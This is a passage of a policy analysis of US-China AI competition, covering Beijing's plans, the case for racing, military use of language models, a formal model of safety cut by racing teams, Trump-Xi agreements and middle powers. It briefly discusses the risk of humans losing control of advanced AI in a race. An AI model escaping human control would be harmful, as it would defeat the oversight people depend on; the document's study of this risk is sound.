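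China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 prioritises embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Chan told Congress that embodied AI is also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund, and that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors. He also calls the chip programme "Manhattan Project-like", but its goal is self-sufficiency, which China could reach without beating anyone.

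Beijing also set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. Both governments want to lead, but neither has officially defined winning as building a particular AI system.

### Does China want AGI?

Chan sees China as running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption and physical machines, and says AGI is not Beijing's goal. He added that if the competition depended only on compute and AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

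Some Chinese lab leaders, however, have named AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's destination was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, and in September 2025 he described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence.

These statements are compatible, because a company can have a goal that its government does not share. The race argument depends on whether the Chinese government uses its resources to support the labs' goal. So far it has spent most of its AI money on chips, left the labs to find investors and held back H200s that they wanted. A government racing to AGI would probably have let those chips in.

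Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. That claim was safer in 2025 than it is in late 2026, because Beijing now restricts researchers' travel and has discussed limiting foreign access to its best models, and Washington has held back new American ones. These measures would also make sense for governments that fear hackers or the loss of trade secrets, so they are weak evidence of a race to AGI.

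### Winning by adoption

Jeffrey Ding, who in 2019 thought people were exaggerating China's position in AI, has a different theory of what winning means. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy. The country that invents one, or dominates the new industry around it, does not necessarily gain the most.

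Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemistry and its firms dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories, and the colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy. In both cases the gains took decades, so a few months' lead in invention would have made very little difference.

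If AI works the same way, Beijing has chosen a sensible goal but may not reach it. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Current data are mixed.

China is far ahead in the number of factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, nearly nine times the roughly 34,000 in the United States. But China has over 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million, so the two countries installed roughly the same number per worker. Many of these robots also repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

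Humanoid robots are a better test of embodied AI, though few have been made so far. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025, and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoids on their assembly lines. He thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but expects them to struggle to match Chinese production.

Which country leads in chatbot use depends on how users are counted. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16 percent of working-age Chinese. China's official internet survey had already counted 515 million users by June 2025, over a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate starts from its own usage data and probably misses many people who use Doubao or DeepSeek, while a survey can include people who have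 tried a chatbot only once.

None of these figures measures productivity across the economy, the subject of Ding's theory. Neither country has clearly won on adoption. The United States may be ahead in office work and programming, and China has the better base for putting AI into machines.

The theory could also fail for AI. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories around it. A capable AI agent could do part of the equivalent work itself, for instance by rewriting a company's old software. AI would then spread faster, and a lead at the frontier would be worth more. Ding's historical cases cannot settle this, because no earlier technology could help with its own adoption in this way.

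### The argument for racing

People who want the United States to go as fast as possible usually reason like this:

1. The first country to build very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage over all others.
2. China is trying to get there first.
3. If the United States holds back, China will win.
4. So the United States must not slow down.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind the first step the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that each generation of models would build the next one faster and a small lead would grow. The leader could use that lead to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could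 be decisive", and the American lead is about that long.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI do not last because software spreads so easily. It cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Such percentages are hard to interpret, but Chinese labs have so far caught up with every clear American advance within a little over a year, which supports the paper's argument.

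Defenders of the doctrine can answer that this record comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. But the follower would get the same speedup six months later, so the gap in ability could become enormous while the follower stayed six months behind.

The leader would therefore have to use those six months, for example to cripple the rival's AI programme or its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Others think spies would soon take the leader's methods abroad. The first premise is possible, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the best-known critics of the race story, accepts that AI could at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent.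 But it requires a sudden acceleration and a leader that uses it successfully, and there is no direct evidence yet that a leader could do so.

Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly disputes the second premise. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company that wants fewer rules has an obvious reason to make this claim, although the 2030 date matches the one in Beijing's 2017 plan.

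Defenders of the race framing reply that Beijing's intentions matter less than the labs' results. Chinese labs are months behind and some openly pursue AGI, so they would probably get there soon after the Americans whether or not the state had planned it. This is a fair answer, but those who give it can no longer claim that China as a country is sprinting for superintelligence. The competition between the labs is real, but on the public evidence, the claim of a national sprint is mostly an American construction.

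American policy doesn't fit the claim very well either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of the H200. If officials believed that a few months would decide who runs the world, they would be unlikely to sell China chips in return for a 25 percent share.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how much restraint is at issue. Government access to a model up to 30 days before release would use up at most a third of a three-month lead, or a sixth of a six-month one. The actual loss would be smaller, because a lab can go on using the model internally and developing the next one. A two-year American pause, however, would probably let Chinese labs overtake American ones, even though they would lose some of the ideas and outputs they learn from.

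Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. But some of his evidence comes from environmental rules for the car industry, and it is unclear how far this applies to training frontier models.

Aschenbrenner also argues that staying ahead helps with safety, because a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to take time making its AI safe, which a country with a rival close behind cannot do. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would be willing to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. But the administration did delay a model over hacking in the summer of 2026, so it will sometimes give up a few weeks for a danger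 it recognises.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without weighing the danger of losing against the dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: the rival might win anyway, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI. In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

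Supporters of racing answer that if China will build the technology regardless, American restraint would leave the danger in place and also lose the United States the race. This argument applies only if the United States slows down alone, so its strength depends largely on whether the two governments could make and verify an agreement to slow down together.

### Language models in the two armed forces

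The contest comes closest to an arms race in military use. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Most of this use is probably office work, such as summarising documents and drafting text.

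The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid is not public. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over the company's refusal to permit the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

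The Chinese evidence consists mostly of research papers, purchase tenders and company advertising. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, who had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta said its terms forbade military use, but it had no way to enforce them. Three days after the report, Meta announced that US defence agencies could use Llama.

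DeepSeek's models now appear more often. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned them, and only one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco advertised the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. None of this proves that Chinese units rely on language models in the field, because a tender shows only what an army wants to buy, and an advertisement is even weaker evidence.

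These records support the race argument's claim that both militaries want the technology and neither will wait for the other. They give less support to the idea that a few months' lead at the frontier decides much. ChatBIT used a small model already well behind the frontier, and reading reports or sorting images does not require the world's best system. Hacking is the most likely exception, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models is wide there and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in November 2026, saying that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

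### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the danger of racing into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest value of

c − s

wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability

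1 − s

Suppose there are two teams with skills of 0.6 and 0.5. If both choose full safety, the stronger team wins by −0.4 to −0.5 and the risk is zero. Now suppose the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The stronger team wins only if

0.6 − s > 0.3, so s < 0.3

The risk of disaster is then above 70 percent. The same team wins as before, so the weaker team's gamble has only increased the danger.

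How low the teams go depends on how much they dislike losing to each other. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity, e. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's skills, the stronger one settles on a safety level of

s = (difference in skill) ÷ e

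up to a maximum of 1. The example above corresponds to an enmity of one-third, since 0.1 ÷ ⅓ = 0.3. At that level, the weaker team values losing at 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so it would gain nothing. At an enmity of 1, the stronger team's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

Both sides of the policy debate can use this formula. With an enmity of one-third, widening the gap in skill from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the risk from 70 to 10 percent, which is Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. But a policy that widens the gap may also increase enmity, and if chip controls doubled both, the risk would not change.

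More teams usually increase the risk. The table shows the average risk in percent, calculated from the model's equilibrium with enmity set to 1 and skills drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any skill, even its own | All teams know all skills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 67 |
| 3 | 67 | 75 |
| 5 | 80 | 83 |
| 10 | 90 | 91 |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and the nearest rival is closer, so a cautious team is more likely to lose. However, if enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows just its own skill, a third team lowers the average risk slightly, from about 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams is likely to have more skill to spare for safety. Knowing the rivals' strength also raises the risk in the table, which weakens the case that openness between labs will calm the race.

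The percentages are results from a simplified model, not forecasts. In the model, one team wins everything at a single moment, every unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and the teams cannot make agreements. The model leaves out safety research that would reduce how much caution slows a team. Real labs release models every few months, can correct some mistakes between releases, and lose customers if their products misbehave. They also copy one another, so a leader's safety methods can spread along with its other ideas.

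A race can give a team an incentive to cut safety even though everyone, including that team, would be better off if nobody did. This applies between American labs as much as between countries, since the leading American labs are only weeks apart. An agreement with China would not remove the pressure between American labs.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met once in 2025 and three times in 2026 before December.

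| Meeting | Results that bear on AI |
|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | A trade truce that suspended new rare earth and Entity List rules |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new framework of "strategic stability", with channels for dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions |

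The meeting in South Korea was about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Beijing's commitments on fentanyl, rare earths, retaliation against American chip companies and access to China's market. These commitments affected the materials and companies behind AI, but not how either country would develop it.

AI had a larger place at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Fudan University scholars wrote that the meeting had brought the subject into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued that Beijing was mainly trying to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, the AI talks were partly a way to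 delay new controls on chips.

The September summit produced the first standing arrangements. The governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for serious AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

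"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The dialogue's title therefore does not mean that either side expects AI far beyond human ability or plans to limit it.

Xi and Trump disagreed openly about AI rules at the White House, where Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 19 November they repeated the exchange in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, because the country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown and might gain from one that mainly binds the country ahead.

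After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This goes further than a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major, how much a human has to do or how either side would check compliance. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds would arguably count as involved.

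Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and he was largely right. It addresses the danger of an accidental war, as do the incident channel and the crisis communications. None of the agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or sets how much safety testing its labs must do, so they do little about the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. They might reduce enmity a little, which in that model would lower that danger too.

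Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.

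## Two powers or many: is the competition dyadic, bipolar or multipolar?

Trump and Xi could agree on a channel for AI incidents on their own, but not on the supply of EUV machines or fast memory, because Dutch and South Korean companies make these. Chatham House's *Where does the UK sit in the global race for AI leadership?* (2026), the announcement of a London event, describes three AI races: one between the United States and China alone, and two with more contestants, between laboratories and between countries trying to spread the technology through their economies.

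### Dyads, poles and blocs

A dyad is a pair of parties, and a rivalry is dyadic if each side's choices are mainly responses to the other's. Polarity describes a whole system by the number of powers that far outweigh everyone else: one in a unipolar system, two in a bipolar one, and three or more in a multipolar one.

Two countries can react mainly to each other (a dyadic competition) without outweighing all others (a bipolar one). India and Pakistan have answered each other's weapons tests and troop movements for decades, but they don't dominate the world. Two powers could also outweigh all others while each mostly attended to its own affairs. So even if only two countries build the best AI models, they may not be reacting mainly to each other.

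The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of polarity in 1979. He identified great powers by their combined standing in population and territory, resources, economy, armed forces, and political stability and competence. He counted states, not alliances, and considered Europe before the First World War multipolar because each of its two opposing alliances contained several great powers. By the same reasoning, two groups of countries around Washington and Beijing would not make AI bipolar.

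Waltz also warned against weighing a state's strengths one sector at a time, since a state can use one strength to make up for lacking another. In October 2025, for example, China offset its weakness in chips by threatening to withhold rare earths. A "bipolar AI order" is therefore a looser idea than a bipolar world, and a country's rank in AI is weak evidence of its overall power.

Waltz assumed that the poles are states. Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in his 2021 essay *The Technopolar Moment* that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right, because they control the digital spaces where people work and trade, and they set many of the rules there. If he is right, Google or OpenAI might be a pole, and counting only states would leave it out.

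### Three tests of a pole

There is no accepted test for a pole in AI. Three questions together come close to what Waltz had in mind:

1. Do the country's own labs train models at most a few months behind the best?
2. Does the country control inputs that others need, such as chips, the machines that make them or large amounts of compute?
3. Could it keep building and running such models if the other powers refused to supply it?

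| Country or group | Near-frontier models | Inputs it controls | Could it withstand denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Chip design, chipmaking equipment, most compute | Mostly |
| China | Yes | Rare earths, its own chips in small numbers | So far, with rented and smuggled chips |
| European Union | No | ASML's machines | No |
| United Kingdom | No, except at American-owned Google DeepMind | Little | No |
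| South Korea | Not quite | Most fast memory | No |
| Japan | No | Chipmaking equipment and materials | No |
| India | No | Little beyond skilled engineers | No |
| Canada | No | Energy and minerals | No |
| Gulf states | No | Money and energy | No |

A cutoff of rare earths or Taiwanese chips would delay new American data centres, but American companies could keep training on the chips they already own. China's result on the third test is unusual because Washington has been denying it chips since 2022. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier, although about half of their compute may come from smuggled chips and chips rented from foreign owners. If the November 2026 rule on remote access works, the next few years will be a stricter test of whether those labs can keep up.

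The EU's best-known lab is Mistral, in Paris. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes its growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money, and its expansion into hosting other developers' models and selling European compute. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from investors. Five American companies were expected to spend 20 times that combined €30 billion (about $35 billion) in 2026 alone. The first gigafactories are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

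South Korea comes closest to passing the first test. Its government runs a contest among domestic groups to build a "sovereign" model, and its science ministry counts eight Korean entries on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025. Korean labs added four more in the first half of 2026. Brookings considers this striking for a country with far fewer resources, but judges the models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. If the limit were loosened to, say, two years behind the frontier, South Korea and France would probably pass the first test, but they would still fail the third because they depend on American processors.

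Japan is concentrating on AI for machines. Noetra, a company with 44 investors and the backing of a government agency, plans to build a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Its cluster will have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which Washington could withhold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make more than 200 times that many AI chips in 2026.

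The Gulf states use their money and energy to attract American chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. The chips need American licences, and early reports suggested that American companies would use most of the chips. The campus gives the UAE income and some bargaining power but does not make it independent. Emirati researchers have also drawn on both powers for their reasoning model K2 Think, released in September 2025, which used Qwen weights from China's Alibaba and chips from the American company Cerebras.

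Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school in Cambridge. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent company, so some of Britain's sovereign AI funding has gone to a business with American roots. India has chosen start-ups such as Sarvam AI to build models for its own languages, and Canada's Cohere sells models to businesses, but neither country makes advanced AI chips.

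Foreign customers were denied access to a US model on a small scale when they lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They could still use GPT-5.5 or download the weights of Chinese models, so the episode was more a test of their dependence on one company than on the United States.

Only the United States and China pass the first test, and no other country passes the third.

### Counting the poles

The tests ignore how much larger one power is than another. A standard formula for concentration takes size into account:

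N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one country's share of some resource, and N is the effective number of poles. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. Two countries with half each give N = 2, and four with a quarter each give N = 4. Squaring makes small shares almost disappear. Suppose one country has 75 percent, a second has 15 percent and ten others have 1 percent each:

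0.75² + 0.15² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.001 = 0.586

N = 1 ÷ 0.586 ≈ 1.7

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If 18 other countries have 1 percent each, the result is:

0.72² + 0.10² + 18 × 0.01² ≈ 0.530

N = 1 ÷ 0.530 ≈ 1.9

For notable models, the South Korean ministry's figures for 2025 are 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean ones. The shares are 57.8, 34.3 and 7.8 percent:

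0.578² + 0.343² + 0.078² ≈ 0.458

N = 1 ÷ 0.458 ≈ 2.2

This calculation leaves out all other countries. If ten of them had produced one notable model each, N would be 2.6. A notable model also isn't necessarily near the frontier, because it can qualify by being widely cited or used. Stanford counts fewer models, 50 American and 30 Chinese, but the ratio is almost the same, so the choice of list matters less than what is counted.

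| Resource | Shares (percent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | US 72, China 10, others 18 | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI compute, with 6 points of rented American compute moved to China | US 66, China 16, others 18 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Notable models, 2025 | US 58, China 34, South Korea 8 | 2.2 |
| New factory robots, 2024 | China 54, US 6, others 40 | 2.2–3.4 |
| EUV machines | Netherlands 100 | 1 |
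| AI compute, by company that owns it | Five American companies, 71 together | 10 at most |

The ranges depend on whether one country holds everything under "others" or many small ones share it. The robot shares use the International Federation of Robotics' figure for America and its figure for China, 54 percent of installations, as cited by Brookings. In the last row, N is highest if the five companies own equal amounts and all other owners are tiny, which gives 1 ÷ (5 × 0.142²) ≈ 9.9.

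The number of poles and the leader therefore both depend on the layer. China leads in robots. By this measure, the Netherlands is the only pole in EUV lithography, although it trains no frontier model and the US government influences where the machines go.

A result near 2 does not prove that there are two poles, either. One country with 70 percent and thirty with 1 percent each give:

1 ÷ (0.70² + 30 × 0.01²) ≈ 2.0

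That system has one dominant power and no rival, yet it scores the same as an even split between two powers. The compute figures look more like the first case, since the rest of the world together has more AI compute than China. The shares of notable models are closer to those of two real competitors.

### Which countries do research together

Scientific collaboration shows how other countries have aligned over a longer period. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with later papers that cited them.

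Raw counts of joint papers favour countries that publish a lot. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote only 52. But the French share was 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers and 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore calculated how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if researchers found foreign partners at random, given each country's totals. They then compared this with the real number:

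z = (actual − expected) ÷ standard deviation

A tie counted as significant if z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Their joint papers had increased since 2000, but by less than expected from the growth of their research.

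Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, both in joint papers and in how often researchers cited one another. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both powers. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States.

These groups are not entirely firm. Australia and Spain draw closer to both powers in one part of the analysis but are among the countries converging on China in another. The data on joint papers also end before the release of ChatGPT and the October 2022 export controls, and labs keep much of their best work unpublished.

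Research ties are also a poor guide to alliances. South Korea, Singapore and India all drew closer to Chinese science, but have since joined an American-led group meant to reduce dependence on China. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea of two closed camps, because so many countries were strengthening ties with both.

### How Washington and Beijing court the rest

The United States offers other countries technology, through the export packages that Trump ordered in July 2025, and membership of a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. The State Department launched the group in December 2025, and it covers minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026),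 and 35 countries had signed a separate American statement on access to AI. The EU joined Pax Silica in June, after initial opposition from France.

Members want different things from the group. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian media presented it mainly as a chip project, while others saw a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints. The State Department has always described it as more about AI than semiconductors.

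In November 2026 ten countries, including India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration covers ports, power systems and digital platforms as well as chips. It has five working groups but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Some EU governments worried that such broad rules would restrict their freedom to make technology policy.

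Washington may also want Pax Silica members to stay out of competing initiatives. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. Brookings notes that the draft never mentions China, so the wording could also cover a project that Europe, Japan and South Korea set up for themselves.

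The rival initiative the drafters had in mind was probably China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, among others, and reports that Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the conference and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

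The two groups are similar in size, but Pax Silica includes the home countries of ASML and the leading memory makers. Apart from China, none of the WAICO founders that these reports mention holds a comparable chokepoint, so WAICO does little to help Chinese labs get chips. Its members matter more as future users of Chinese technology, and China can offer them open-weight models that are free to download and that American officials cannot switch off.

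Beijing calls its own organisation, WAICO, open and the American one, Pax Silica, closed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the declaration's signatories as "an exclusive small circle". But China excludes foreign companies from parts of its AI market and restricts mineral exports. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, so for now a country can accept offers from both sides.

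### What middle powers can do

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Most governments combine these strategies.

Specialising is easiest for a country that already has an industry to build on. The Bennett School reports that Vietnam, for example, wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. Aligning with the United States gives a country access to the best models and chips, on terms that Washington can change. Hedging by using both American and Chinese models reduces that risk, but the country still depends on foreign suppliers.

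Brookings argues for a "modular" form of shared sovereignty, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where a Chinese control system would be unacceptable at any price. Competing on price would fail, because China had about 2 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, four and a half times as many as Japan.

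Governments would create the market by promising to buy. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, and 1.5 percent of that would equal the €30 billion gigafactory programme. Airbus grew into a rival to Boeing partly because it had firm orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had standards committees but little capital and no product of its own, and it never produced a serious competitor to American cloud providers.

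The plan is more realistic than a European or Japanese attempt to overtake OpenAI, but it would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. New joint EU borrowing would face demands for unanimity. Noetra, which Brookings proposes as a starting point, will run on American chips. The partners would gain some bargaining power and a fallback if a supplier failed them, but they would not become a third pole.

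Other proposals avoid a permanent bloc. In a speech quoted by Hague (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for "building coalitions that work", one issue at a time. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to reform existing institutions, agree on norms for new threats, form smaller networks and build their own capacities. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), a joint statement published on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

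Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

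- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, which has tested leading American and Chinese models. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, an offer few other governments could make. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

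Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which is an advantage over Pax Silica and WAICO. But the group works by consensus, so either country can block or weaken a text. In Shenzhen, less than two weeks before Burnham's announcement, Trump had argued against AI regulation. Xi is more likely to support the principle of human control, but letting outside experts inspect Chinese labs would be a much larger concession. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call OpenAI's, but his office mentioned no contact with a Chinese lab.

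In a March report on AI governance, Chatham House (2026) called coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions because Washington and Beijing put national advantage first. It advised governments to prepare for the aftermath of an AI crisis, when they might be more willing to act. By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described middle powers as increasingly aware of the need to cooperate. These views are compatible because middle powers can work together without persuading Washington or Beijing. A vague agreement in 2027 seems more likely than one with real inspections, unless an accident changes the politics.

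### Five descriptions and their weak points

The case for calling the competition **dyadic** is that only two countries field near-frontier models and their governments react quickly to each other. China, for example, responded within a day with its metals ban of December 2024. But the term also requires that each side's choices be mainly responses to the other's, which is the weakest part of the case. This describes trade measures well but labs badly, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have rivals at home who are only weeks behind. The order against Fable 5 also grew out of a dispute between Washington and an American company.

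The argument for calling AI **bipolar** is that no third country passes the first or the third test. The argument is weak because it assumes that China and the United States are in the same class. They nearly are in models, but the American share of compute is seven times China's. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Randall Schweller described the international system as "unbalanced bipolarity", a phrase that fits frontier AI even better.

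Supporters of **US primacy** would reply that such a large imbalance means there is only one pole. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world as a whole was neither bipolar nor multipolar, because the United States was still safely above China. In AI, the United States has the best models, most of the compute and laws that apply to foreign factories. The weakest step in the argument is from resources to results. The United States has seven times China's compute but leads by three to six months, and China's threat over rare earths made Washington back down.

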